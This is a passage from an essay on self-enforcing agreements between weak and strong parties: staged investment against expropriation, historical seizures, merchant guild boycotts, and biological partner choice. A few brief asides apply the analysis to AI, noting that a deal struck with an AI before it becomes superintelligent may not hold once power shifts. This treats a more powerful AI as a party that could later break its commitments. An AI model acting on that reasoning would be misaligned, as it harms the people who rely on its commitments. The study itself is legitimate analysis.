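payment now + δ × (value of the rest of the agreement) ≥ output now.

This is the self-enforcing constraint, and it must hold in every round, even when output is unexpectedly high. The company's constraint is that it will carry on only if it expects its future profits to be at least zero.

For example, suppose output doesn't depend on luck and an investment of I produces √(40 × I), so each extra unit invested adds less than the one before. The efficient investment is 10, which produces 20 and leaves a gain of 10 to share. Let δ be 0.5, so the government is quite impatient.

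If the agreement is the same in every round, the government must get half of the output to be worth trusting. The best the company can then do is to invest only 2.5. That produces 10, of which the government takes 5 and the company keeps 2.5 after its costs. The whole agreement is worth 5 to the company. It can do better with a schedule that changes over time:

| Round | Company invests | Output | Payment to government | Company's profit | What keeping the agreement is worth to the government |
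|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 + 0.5 × 13.3 = 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 + 0.5 × 20 = 13.3 |
| 3 and later | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 |

In every row, keeping the agreement is worth exactly as much to the government as the output it could seize. Investment starts low because the large payments are still two rounds away, and an impatient government puts little value on them. As the payments get closer, the government has more to lose by cheating, so the company can safely invest more. This schedule is worth 8.3 to the company instead of 5.

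The company's profits fall because the payments it promised at the beginning come due, and from round three it only covers its costs. An observer who arrived then might think the government had pressured the company into worse terms, although both sides had agreed to these terms at the start. The obsolescing bargain can therefore be part of a good plan as well as a sign of a broken promise.

The company gives up less to a more patient government. At δ = 0.9, the company can invest 4.1 in the first round and reach 10 in the sixth, after which the government needs only 2 of the 10 gained in each round. The agreement is then worth 84.7 to the company, against 81 for the best unchanging one. Staging therefore adds much less than it did with an impatient government.

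Thomas and Worrall proved that investment eventually becomes efficient if δ is above a critical value, which is 0.5 in this example. Below that value, investment still grows but levels off below the efficient level, and the company's expected profits fall to zero. If small investments are productive enough, some agreement is possible even with a very impatient government. If output per unit invested has an upper limit, the company shouldn't invest at all when δ is low enough.

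When returns vary with luck, a very good year makes seizure more tempting, so the company has to promise the government more in future. It doesn't withdraw that promise after a bad year. Similar results hold if the capital lasts for many rounds, or if the government is risk-averse but not too strongly so.

The model assumes that the government can't run the project alone. If it could earn p a round after a seizure, then at δ = 0.9 it would need 2 + 0.9p a round to refrain from seizing an efficient project, or 7.4 if p is 6. Once p is above about 8.9, the company can't pay enough, because there is only 10 to share.

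### Does anyone really do this?

Theodore Moran found that chemical companies departed from the best engineering plan so that they would have "something new to offer" when governments put pressure on them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. The company later resumed work in six separate stages because, one executive explained, it wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there".

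Governments also accept late payment. Many offer tax holidays, in which a new company pays no tax for some years. In the early 1970s "fade-in" agreements became popular, and Andean Pact countries required new foreign firms to sell a 51% stake over 15 to 20 years. Thomas and Worrall's model explains such arrangements well, but it isn't the only explanation. A productive country might offer a tax holiday that a less productive country couldn't afford to copy, to show that it expects companies to stay and pay taxes later.

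Delay helps only if the parties can also vary the size of the exchange. In the running example, the stronger party can take all 10 in the first round. If p is 0, the agreement must therefore be worth at least 10 to the stronger party from the start, whether the payments come early or late. The weaker party saves money only by putting less at risk while the payments are still far away. This is hard to do with a bridge, because a half-built bridge is useless.

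The constraint also suggests that the risk of seizure grows as the last planned stage nears completion, or when the company has no further project that the government wants. A company that finishes early to save on construction costs may lose the protection that unfinished stages provide.

### What forgiveness costs the company

In Thomas and Worrall's renegotiation-proof version, if the government seizes the output, the company goes back to the first stage, in which it invests little and pays nothing, instead of leaving forever. The company has no reason to waive this response, because its own prospects are best in the first stage.

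A fresh start is a much milder penalty for the government than losing the company for good, so the agreement must give the government more to lose. In the example with δ = 0.9, investment must start at about 1, rise to 4.6 in the second round and reach 10 in the third. The agreement is worth 64 to the government and 30 to the company. If everyone knew that the company would leave forever after a seizure, the government would get 13 and the company 85. A company that would come back therefore earns almost two-thirds less, even if no seizure ever happens.

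Efficient investment also requires more patience, with a discount factor δ of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. Even as δ approaches 1, the government gets at least two-thirds of the gains, whereas a company that could commit to leaving might keep nearly all of them.

### Why a larger investment can be safer

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company starts small because a large output would tempt the government to seize it. Cole and English reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Direct Investment*. They model a small developing country with random production shocks and find that more investment makes seizure less likely, under assumptions they consider reasonable. A government may seize property out of desperation when times are bad, or out of opportunism when there is a lot to take. The government's preferences determine which motive dominates.

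In Tomz and Wright's version of the model, a larger project can be less tempting to seize. Suppose a government's welfare from an income of c is −1/c, so extra income matters much more to it when it is poor. A project produces 10 and the company is due 4. By seizing the 4, the government raises its income from 6 to 10 and its welfare by 0.067. If the project produces 20 and the company is due 8, seizure raises the government's income from 12 to 20 but its welfare by only 0.033. Doubling the project therefore halves the temptation, as long as the government would lose the same future benefits in both cases. If the project produces only 5, the temptation is twice as large as it was at 10.

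The effect reverses for a government that cares less about risk. If its welfare is 2√c, doubling the project makes seizure about 40% more tempting. The case for building small therefore depends partly on whether the partner is more likely to seize the project in a famine or in a boom.

A single small investor has little reason to consider how his plant affects the safety of everyone else's. Cole and English found that many small investors together may not invest the best total amount.

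Tomz and Wright also studied countries that can raise money by borrowing and by selling shares in projects. In one simulation, a government that defaulted lost only future loans, and one that seized projects lost only future projects. Investment was nearly efficient and theft was very rare, because the government owed lenders and investors too little individually to make cheating either group worthwhile. In another, either kind of theft damaged the government's relationships with both groups. Governments that stole from one group then nearly always stole from the other at once, since they had little left to protect.

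Tomz and Wright found that defaults and seizures came in alternating waves over much of the twentieth century. This pattern looks more like their first simulation. It also suggests that a weaker party should be careful about threatening to withdraw everything at once, because a partner with nothing left to lose may as well seize all the assets.

### Starting small with a stranger

The idea of paying late applies beyond mines. In 2002 Debraj Ray studied a principal who can keep each current promise and an agent who may be tempted to cheat. He proved that every efficient schedule eventually gives the agent terms as good as any efficient self-enforcing schedule could. The agent gets its best terms last because the prospect of them keeps it honest in earlier rounds.

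Starting small also helps the weaker party learn whether its partner is patient. Joel Watson analysed partnerships that start small in articles from 1999 and 2002. Suppose the weaker party in the running example thinks its partner has only a 5% chance of being patient. An impatient partner has a δ of 0.4, too low to keep the bargain, and would cheat on a full-sized exchange, causing the weaker party to lose 5 of its goods. Starting at full size is then worth 0.05 × 60 − 0.95 × 5 = −1.75 to the weaker party, so it would rather not trade.

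If the weaker party starts the exchange at a tenth of full size, it risks only 0.5. It can then raise the stakes by half each round and reach full size in the seventh, which makes the attempt worth about 1.6. It shouldn't raise them faster, because the impatient partner would then do better by cooperating at first and cheating when the stakes were higher.

Sticking to the schedule is difficult, though. After one honest round, the weaker party believes that its partner is patient, so it wants to move to full-size exchanges immediately. An impatient partner who foresees this will be honest once and then take everything. Watson's 1999 article is about which schedules the partners will keep when they are free to revise them.

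### Hostages and deposits

A stronger party can also make itself easier to trust by handing something over. Oliver Williamson discussed this in a 1983 article on using hostages to support trade. A hostage makes a promise believable if the giver would hate to lose it. But the other side might keep the hostage even after the promise is fulfilled, so the ideal hostage is worth a lot to the giver and nothing to the holder. Williamson therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

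Money is a poor hostage because whoever holds it would like to keep it. The scheme in *Refundable Deposits* therefore leaves the money with a neutral intermediary until the game ends. This can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round will be the last.

Suppose the bargain in the running example has a known final round and p is 0. The stronger party would gain 6 by cheating in that round. If it deposits 2 in each of the last four rounds, including the final one, it gets 8 back for staying honest. Honesty then brings it 4 − 2 + 8 = 10 in the final round, the same as a breach. In earlier rounds, honesty brings it more than a breach would. The deposits earn no interest, but waiting for the refund costs the stronger party only about 1 in present value.

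*Refundable Deposits* proves a general version of this result. If players pay small deposits over a long game, the total grows with the number of rounds while its cost in present value stays below a fixed limit. Only the intermediary needs the power to commit itself. It must be able to see what everyone did, keep the money safe and follow a rule fixed before the game begins. A company and a government could probably find a foreign bank to do this.

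### When power is about to shift

A company can slow the loss of its bargaining power by building more slowly, but sometimes power shifts for reasons neither side controls. James Fearon made the problem these shifts create central to the study of war in a 1995 article on why states fight when both could do better by negotiating. A state that will be stronger later may sincerely offer generous terms now, but nothing will make it honour them once it is strong. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

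Suppose two states share territory worth 10 a round, and δ is 0.9. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and an 80% chance from the next round on. The winner keeps the territory for good, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1 in every round. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 6 − 1 = 5 a round, worth 50. If it waits, it can get at most 10 this round and 1 a round after that, because the rising state will leave it only what it could then expect from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10 + 9 = 19, so the declining state attacks now.

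Both states would prefer a permanent division of 6 and 4, which would be worth 60 instead of 50 to the declining state and 40 instead of 30 to the rising state. They can't have it because both know the rising state would demand more in the next round.

If the probability rose by only five percentage points, from 40% to 45%, the declining state would not attack. Taking 10 now and a position worth 45 in the next round is worth 50.5, slightly more than fighting. The same calculation can hold at every later step, so a state that declines slowly may have good reason to give way each time and still end up with almost nothing.

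A weaker party that can only withhold its cooperation has fewer options than Fearon's declining state, which has an army. The weaker party's best option may be to collect as much as possible while the other side still needs its cooperation. Promises of later payment work well in Thomas and Worrall's model, but they are worth little if they come due after power has shifted. A deal made with an AI before it becomes superintelligent has this weakness.

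### The record of seizures

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a well-designed agreement is never broken, but in practice governments have seized many firms' property. Stephen Kobrin, cited by Thomas and Worrall, counted at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries that had to give up their property between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up 4.4% of the total value of foreign-owned firms in those countries.

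Researchers usually measure expropriation by counting acts instead of firms, where an act is the forced transfer of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counted 598 acts between 1960 and 1985, or about 23 a year. They were most frequent in the 1970s and dropped sharply after 1980. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that the decline continued into the early 1990s.

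Kennedy attributes 374 of the 598 acts to 28 of the more than 300 governments that held power in the 79 countries studied. Most of the 28 had come to power by force or at independence, in countries where foreigners controlled important industries, and they seized firms in every major sector. Their leaders were often trying to end foreign domination, and may have valued that much more than the revenue. An estimate of p that counts only money would have been far too low for them.

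Thomas and Worrall still thought that many seizures had economic causes. Both views may be right, because Kobrin found that only a small minority of the countries that took foreign property carried out mass seizures for ideological reasons. A company could reasonably use the model when dealing with an ordinary government, but it needed to know when that was no longer the case.

Governments' fear of losing future investment was probably one cause of the decline, since many developing countries needed more foreign capital after the oil shocks and the growth of their debts. Kobrin gave other reasons too. By 1976 governments had already nationalised nearly all of the most sensitive industries, such as mining and petroleum. They had also become better at regulating foreign firms, so they could get much of what they wanted without owning them. And resentment of colonial rule had faded.

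Seizures then increased again. Hajzler and Rosborough (2016), in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, counted 162 expropriations in 44 countries between 1990 and 2014, or six or seven a year, far fewer than in the 1970s. The number rose until 2010 and fell after 2011. Venezuela accounted for almost a quarter of the total. Resource industries made up 44% and public utilities 11%, both more than their share of developing countries' economies.

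The timing of nationalisations broadly followed mineral and energy prices. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalisations worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In a summary for VoxEU, they explain that the results also hold within a single country over time, so they don't just reflect differences between well-governed and badly governed oil states. This looks more like opportunism than desperation, as with the king and the treasure ship.

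Weak institutions may matter partly because, as Olson argued, rulers who expect a short reign take more. Christensen examined seizures in seven mineral sectors in 27 developing countries between 1960 and 2002. The data largely supported the prediction that where political competition is weak, a little more of it makes seizure more likely. Elections make a president more careful only when voters respond strongly enough to his actions.

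A new government may also break a bargain because corruption led the old one to allow too much investment. Hajzler and Rosborough found that weak protection for investors was associated with more seizures only in countries with above-average corruption. They explain this with a model based on Thomas and Worrall's. In their model, a safe agreement keeps investment low at first to avoid seizure, but a corrupt official can take a bribe to let a company invest more. The company then has more at stake than the agreement can protect, and a later government that owes the official nothing seizes the company's assets.

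Governments still seize foreign companies' assets. In June 2025 Niger's military government announced that it was nationalising Somaïr, a uranium mining company majority-owned by the French firm Orano. In January of that year, Mali's government seized about three tonnes of gold from the Canadian company Barrick, which then suspended work at its mines there. A Malian court put the mines under a temporary administrator so that they could reopen without Barrick's consent. Under a settlement in November, Barrick got the mines back and dropped its arbitration claims, and Mali released four of the company's employees. Gold prices had reached record highs that year, and soldiers had taken power in coups in both countries.

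The dispute in Mali shows how little a company can withhold once its mine is operating. Barrick stopped work, but the ore and machines stayed at the mine, and the government held both prisoners and gold that it could use in bargaining.

### How much of this was punishment?

Foreign companies sometimes have protection that the weaker party in the theory lacks. Their home governments may impose sanctions, and tribunals may order compensation. If host governments leave a mine alone because they fear these punishments, the mine's safety is not evidence that withholding works.

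Some home governments have tried to protect their investors. Tomz and Wright cite research showing that before the Second World War governments occasionally used force to recover their citizens' direct investments, though not to help holders of foreign bonds. When Argentina seized the assets of the Spanish oil company Repsol in 2012, Spain said it would restrict imports of fuel from Argentina.

Cutting aid to deter seizures can fail badly. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and failed to meet its legal obligations within six months. The United States used it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the distribution facilities of three American oil companies. Having already lost its aid, the Sri Lankan government then nationalised almost all the other petroleum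 marketing facilities. Similar experiences in Peru and Bolivia persuaded many that cutting aid endangered American property as much as it protected it, and the United States effectively dropped the rule in 1973.

Investment treaties are a more serious complication. Guzmán (1997) argues in *Bilateral Investment Treaties* that these treaties let developing countries make binding commitments to investors, which the host government in Thomas and Worrall's model can't do. However, Thomas and Worrall point out that the international centre for investment disputes can't extract more compensation than the host country is willing to pay. Guzmán also warns that the treaties may leave developing countries as a group worse off by making them compete harder for investment.

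Treaties can't explain the fall in seizures around 1980, because governments signed most of them in the 1990s or later. The number of seizures rose again between 1990 and 2010 despite the treaties, although it might have risen further without them. The link with oil prices doesn't show whether governments fear a fixed penalty or the loss of future investment, because a high price makes seizure more profitable in either case.

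Comparing industries is more informative. A treaty generally protects a mine and a factory alike, but a factory that needs foreign parts and new designs loses much more when its owner leaves. If fear of losing the owner's cooperation matters, we would expect governments to seize mines more often than factories, and they do. This isn't proof, because mines also arouse stronger national feelings and offer more opportunities for bribery.

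There is better evidence that companies stay away when they expect to lose their property. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (2017) found that a one-standard-deviation reduction in the risk of seizure was associated with 72% more foreign direct investment. This is a correlation, and safer countries may attract companies for other reasons. But it suggests that a government with a reputation for seizing property may lose a lot of investment, even if no company tries to punish it.

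## Organising a boycott by many weak traders

A government that seizes one company's mine may lose very little if the others keep investing. Medieval rulers had the same advantage over the foreign merchants who visited their ports. In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued that merchant guilds, associations of traders from one town or region, reduced this advantage by organising boycotts. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif 2006) presents the same model with more history.

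The merchants in the model can't punish a ruler; they can only stay away. Greif thinks this was usually realistic, because until the fifteenth century strong castles made it risky to attack a distant port. Unlike the villagers Leeson studied, the merchants could at least keep their goods out of the ruler's reach.

### Why a lone merchant has little influence

Suppose a ruler collects 20n − n² in tolls each round when n merchants visit. Each extra merchant adds less than the one before, and an eleventh would reduce the total. Ten merchants bring in 100 a round. If one leaves, the other nine still bring in 99.

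Suppose the ruler can rob a merchant of goods worth 12. If only the victim leaves, the ruler loses 1 in every later round. At δ = 0.9 that loss has a present value of 9, so the robbery is profitable. If all ten merchants leave, he loses 100 a round, which has a present value of 900 and far exceeds the 12 he gains. His payoff after breach, p, is 99 in the first case and 0 in the second.

A lone merchant can protect himself by leaving while trade is small. When only five merchants visit, losing one costs the ruler 11 a round, worth 99 in total. But when trade grows to the level that is best for everyone, the last merchant adds almost nothing, so the ruler loses little when that merchant leaves. Greif and his co-authors proved that at this level, no equilibrium can keep even a very patient ruler honest if only the merchants he cheats leave.

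It helps a little if the victim's friends leave too. With ten merchants, one friend is enough, because losing two merchants costs the ruler 4 a round, worth 36. If 1,000 small merchants share the same trade, robbing one brings only 0.12, but at least 12 must leave to make the robbery unprofitable. With 100,000 merchants, the number is 116. As the number of merchants grows, a circle of friends that stays the same size eventually becomes too small to deter the ruler.

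### Why news alone is not enough

When a ruler robs a merchant, a guild can tell all the others and announce a boycott. In theory this may be enough to deter him. The merchants stay away because they expect the ruler to rob anyone who comes, and he would rob them because he expects the boycott to continue whatever he does. Greif found this equilibrium implausible because a ruler desperate for trade has a strong reason to welcome the few merchants willing to ignore the boycott.

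In the example, the first merchant to return brings the ruler 19 a round, worth 171 in later rounds, so the ruler won't rob him of 12. The same is true of each merchant up to the ninth, who is worth 27 in later rounds, but not of the tenth. Nine merchants can therefore return without the guild's help, and the boycott costs the ruler no more than if only the victim had left.

The ruler can also offer special terms to the first merchants who break the boycott. The more complete the boycott is, the more each of these merchants is worth to him, and the better the terms he will offer.

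A boycott sometimes works even if some merchants break it. If each merchant carries goods worth 50, the ruler can credibly promise safety to only seven of them during a boycott. He then loses 9 a round, a loss with a present value of 81. This deters him from robbing one merchant but not from robbing two, who together carry goods worth 100.

To make a boycott complete, a guild needed power over its own members. Local guilds usually had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a merchant whom the guild expelled lost his share of them. Suppose a merchant can earn an extra 5 a round by breaking a two-round boycott, and these earnings are worth 9.5 to him after discounting. If his rights at home are worth slightly more than 1 a round, the threat of losing them for ever is enough to keep him in the boycott.

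The ruler may also gain from facing a strong guild, because merchants who trust him bring more trade. A strong guild also lets merchants pay him a lower toll. If protecting them costs him 9% of the value of their trade, the threat of a complete boycott keeps him honest at δ = 0.9 with a toll of 10%. This may explain why powerful rulers let foreign merchants organise, hold their own courts and elect consuls.

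### Demanding compensation

*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues that a guild may not need power over its members if it demands compensation for the victim. In the example, the ruler would have to pay 13.3 in the next round to cancel his gain of 12.

If nine merchants return before the ruler has paid the first victim, he can treat them honestly and earn 99 a round, which is worth 990. Or he can rob all nine, taking another 108, then pay the first victim and have ten merchants back in the next round. The second option is worth 1,095 to him, so merchants who foresee this will respect the boycott for their own safety.

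The argument requires the guild to end the boycott once the ruler has paid the first victim, and to do nothing for the nine members who broke it. It is hard to imagine nine out of ten members accepting this and sailing back to the same port.

But compensation seems to have mattered in practice. Von der Fehr and Harbord read the evidence as showing that merchants tried to enforce boycotts only after a city had refused to pay. In 1407 the English government negotiated compensation for German merchants who had lost goods to English pirates, because it feared a boycott that would have closed the continent to English cloth.

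Von der Fehr and Harbord also found that whether merchants need a guild depends on how the ruler gains by cheating. If he saves only the extra cost of protecting the merchants he neglects, their individual withdrawals can deter him as well as a full boycott would. If he takes their goods, as in the example, merchants still need a guild.

### The boycotts of Bruges

The best evidence that guilds needed power over their members comes from Bruges, in Flanders, which German merchants boycotted three times between 1280 and 1360. They had won extensive trading privileges there in 1252 and ran a joint office, called a Kontor. By 1280 they were complaining of "all kinds of maltreatment", and they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to the nearby town of Aardenburg. After two years of negotiation, Bruges signed a new agreement and the Germans returned.

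Bruges then ignored its agreement with the Germans, although it respected the rights of the other foreigners. Greif attributes the difference to how the groups were organised. The Italians and Spaniards had strong organisations, but the German Kontor had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges, so it couldn't stop other German merchants from coming to trade during a boycott.

The German towns learned to enforce a boycott in a dispute with Norway. In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, the towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every Kontor. A chronicler reported a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends. Norway had apparently come to depend on German food, so the boycott hurt it much more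 than losing a customer would have.

The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time without the other foreigners. The city then kept its agreements for several decades. This fits Greif's explanation well, although the Germans' trade may also have become more valuable to Bruges since 1280.

The third boycott began in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. By then the German towns had formed a league, the Hansa, which threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges offered trading privileges to Kampen, which was outside the league, and to Cologne, a member. Kampen accepted but Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges gave in.

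### How strong the wider evidence is

Other boycotts had mixed results. One that worked began around 1050, when the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff instead of the 5% that Islamic law allowed. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia, and he removed the extra tariff after a year.

Genoa had less success with Tabriz, in Persia, whose ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340. Genoa banned all trade with the city and enforced the ban. When a sick merchant went home through Tabriz, his father had to justify the journey to the board of overseas trade, which acquitted the merchant because he had carried no goods. In 1344 the ruler promised to repay the traders and treat them well, so Genoa lifted the ban. The traders hurried back, but he didn't protect them. They lost 200,000 lire, and many of them died. The boycott was complete but won only a promise, perhaps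 because the ruler cared little about later trade.

Greif also cites a 1161 agreement between Genoa and a North African ruler. Their trade then more than doubled although customs duties fell only slightly, which shows that security mattered to the merchants. But Genoa and the ruler were political allies, so the agreement isn't good evidence that fear of a boycott provided that security.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject the view that guilds existed to organise boycotts. They point out that most guilds were local and never traded with distant rulers. Guilds paid their own rulers for monopolies, which gave the rulers an easy way to tax trade. In international ports, half a dozen guilds often competed for privileges, so a ruler who cheated one had little reason to expect the others to join a boycott.

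These are strong objections to the idea that merchants founded guilds to discipline foreign rulers, but weaker ones to the claim that some guilds could do so, since the Germans eventually succeeded in Bruges without the other foreign merchants. Greif concentrates on a few well-documented conflicts and doesn't count how often boycotts failed, so his evidence doesn't show how reliable they were.

The monopolies are also part of Greif's explanation, because a guild could control a merchant abroad only if he had something to lose at home. If Greif is right, customers who paid monopoly prices helped pay for the merchants' safety. Greif agrees that the Hansa later used its strength to crush rival traders.

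### The Maghribi traders

Each member of a guild could gain by breaking a boycott, but in some groups people may lose by doing so. Greif's best-known example is the Maghribi traders, the Jewish merchants of North African origin who boycotted Sicily. They relied on agents to sell goods in distant ports, and an agent could easily lie about the price or disappear with the money. Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and in a 1993 article that agents stayed honest because Maghribi traders would not hire anyone who had cheated one of them.

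Greif argues that a merchant will refuse to hire a capable agent who has cheated a stranger, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent can steal 10, and in each round his job has a one-in-five chance of ending for reasons nobody controls. An honest agent finds new work immediately, so at δ = 0.9 a wage of 1 a round is worth 10 to him, which is just enough to keep him from stealing.

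A known cheat has only his present job, because nobody else will hire him when it ends, so that job must pay 2.8 a round to be worth 10. Someone with a clean record can expect other work later, so a merchant can pay him less. Merchants therefore save money by avoiding cheats, and no guild has to make them do it. But this works only while merchants expect one another to avoid cheats. If they expect a cheat to find work as easily as anyone else, they have no reason to refuse him.

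Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), argued that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. They said the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, although a network of trusted associates also helped.

The disagreement is partly about how to read a few letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader accused of embezzlement, complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". Edwards and Ogilvie noted that a translation places the accusation in a court. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. In another case, merchants withheld money they owed to an agent in Tunisia after a trader in Egypt accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the two events were unrelated, while Greif argued that both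 belonged to the same dispute.

In a collection of 745 documents, Greif found at most six court records that might concern disputes with agents. This doesn't settle whether the court kept agents honest, because a court that deters cheating would also hear few cases, as Greif acknowledges. The Jewish court's weakness is better evidence that it didn't. It awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments and had trouble finding agents who moved away. One trader waited about ten years before taking a former partner to court.

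Greif's position is closer to Edwards and Ogilvie's than their debate suggests. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif quotes a 2008 version of Edwards and Ogilvie's paper that called the legal system the traders' main way of enforcing contracts. By 2012 Edwards and Ogilvie thought the evidence was too thin to show how important the legal system was. Greif accepts that courts helped by making cheating public and by defining what counted as cheating. Goldberg (2011) argues in *Making Reputation Work* that the group's opinion did help to enforce agreements, but not in the way Greif proposed.

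The letters are good evidence that a trader with a bad reputation lost business, but less convincing evidence that a whole community refused to deal with him. The agents were also no stronger than the merchants they worked for, so the case is more useful for understanding how a refusal spreads than whether it can restrain someone powerful.

### Cooperation among strangers

The Maghribi traders could ask about an agent before they hired him. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori studied the much harder case of people who know only what has happened to them. The players meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, and they can't recognise one another. Each cooperates until someone defects on him, and then defects on everybody he meets. A single defection therefore spreads until nobody cooperates, and this prospect can deter a player from defecting first if he is patient enough.

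How patient a potential defector must be for a boycott to deter him depends on how quickly defection spreads. As a rough example, suppose he gains 1 a round for 10 rounds before defection spreads back to him, and then loses 1 a round for ever. The later losses deter him only if his discount factor δ is at least 0.93. If the spread takes 20 rounds, as it might in a much larger population, δ must be at least 0.97.

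A second problem with Kandori's scheme is that a player who has just met a defector might prefer to keep cooperating, to avoid spreading defection. Kandori avoided this by assuming that a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that this assumption is unnecessary and that cooperation can survive occasional mistakes if everyone can eventually return to it.

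Cheating one another to spread the news is a poor method for merchants with a grievance against a ruler, because most of the harm would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Kandori's other main result is more useful to them. A community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each person carries a label, such as a licence or a membership, that changes predictably when he cheats.

A boycott needs someone to keep track of which traders have cheated. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) point out that in a large community it would be impractical for every trader to know how all the others had behaved. They argue that the private judges at the medieval Champagne fairs made a reputation system work with much less information. In their model, a merchant only has to ask the judge whether a possible partner has an unpaid judgment.

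### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Even merchants who know what a ruler did may disagree about whether he was entitled to do it. This disagreement is central to Weingast's 1997 article on democracy and the rule of law. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. If he abuses one group, the two groups can stop him only by resisting together, and each loses something by resisting.

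Suppose each of two groups loses 1 by resisting a ruler, who will eventually take 3 a round from each if nobody stops him. At δ = 0.9, losing 1 now to avoid later losses worth 27 is worthwhile, but only if both groups resist. Each group might therefore do nothing because it expects the other to do nothing. The ruler can make this more likely by sharing what he takes from one group with the other.

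Weingast argued that citizens are unlikely to coordinate against a ruler unless they agree on the limits of the ruler's power, and that a constitution or a pact between groups of citizens can help by stating those limits. Merchants planning a boycott face the same problem, although Weingast's citizens can together remove the ruler as well as withhold cooperation.

Merchants in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries seem to have understood this. In 1261 merchants from five towns agreed to stop trading with any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends, and each town appointed a man to judge complaints. When Bruges settled with the Hansa in 1360, the two sides wrote out the merchants' privileges in enough detail "to prevent any one-sided interpretations".

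### Judging whether a boycott would work

A boycott by many weak traders depends mainly on four conditions. Enough of the group must learn about a breach, agree that it is one, and lose something if they break the boycott. The target must also be unable to replace the group.

The group doesn't have to notice every breach if all its members join the boycott. Greif's model assumes only that the chance of discovery is at least as large as the share of merchants whom the ruler cheats. If he robs one merchant in ten, he gains 12 but faces at least a 10% chance of losing 900, an expected loss of at least 90. If some members keep trading and the boycott costs him only 9, the gain of 12 still makes cheating worthwhile, even if he is certain to be caught. Keeping members loyal may therefore be a better use of effort than watching the ruler more closely.

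Traders can most easily agree that a ruler has broken a rule when the rule is a number. It was obvious that Sicily was charging 10% instead of 5%, but much less obvious how much Bruges owed the Germans for damage in other people's war. A ruler who wants to avoid a boycott will probably prefer breaches that are harder to establish, or abuse one unpopular group and leave everyone else alone.

The best test of a member's loyalty is a private offer from the target, such as the one Bruges made to Cologne. A member will probably accept if it has nothing to lose by doing so. Firms or states competing over AI would face similar offers. How long each member can go without the trade also matters, since the poorest may have to give in first.

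Replacements can defeat a boycott even if every member stays loyal. If the ruler loses all ten merchants but attracts five new ones, his revenue recovers to 75, because the first few merchants add the most revenue. With nine new ones it recovers to 99, and he loses no more than if one of the original ten had left. A group planning a boycott should therefore first estimate how many outsiders could replace its members.

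## Switching partners in unequal partnerships in nature

The weaker side can benefit from having other possible partners too. For example, a ruler has more reason to treat a merchant well if the merchant can sell his cargo in another port. Biologists have studied such situations in detail, since many animals, plants and microbes trade food or services with partners that could exploit them.

Biologists distinguish partner choice (leaving a bad partner for another) from partner control (changing a current partner's behaviour by rewarding or penalising it). The two overlap because a partner that loses something when others leave may treat them better to keep them.

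### Biological markets

Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, compared such partnerships to human markets. Two classes of traders each have something the other needs. Members of a class compete for partners by offering better terms, and when one class becomes scarce, its members should get more for what they supply.

Female baboons like to handle other females' infants, but mothers expect grooming first. Henzi and Barrett predicted that females would groom for longer when a group had fewer infants, and found that they did. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, point out that the size of the effect also depended on which female was dominant, so force can change how much grooming a mother gets or even override supply and demand. Biological market theory leaves out force and theft, so a weaker party with plenty of other partners should still check what the stronger party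 could take without giving anything in return.

### The power to end an encounter

Some of the best evidence comes from the cleaner wrasse, a small coral reef fish that may have more than 2,000 encounters a day with "client" fish. It eats parasites off a client's skin, but it prefers the mucus that protects the skin. Most clients feed on plants or plankton, so they can't respond by eating the cleaner, but they can swim off.

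Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, showed that this power to leave can turn exploitation into mutual benefit. In their model, the cleaner chooses how much harm, h, to do per unit of time, and the client then chooses how long to stay, t. Without harm, each would gain 1 − e^(−t/k), which grows more slowly as the parasites run out. The constant k sets how quickly they run out. Harm reduces the client's gain by ht and increases the cleaner's by cht, so c measures the temptation to cheat.

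If k is 1, the client's benefit from cleaning grows at a rate of e^(−t). The client leaves when that rate has fallen to h, which happens at t = ln(1/h), so a greedier cleaner gets shorter visits. The cleaner's total payoff is

1 − h + ch × ln(1/h),

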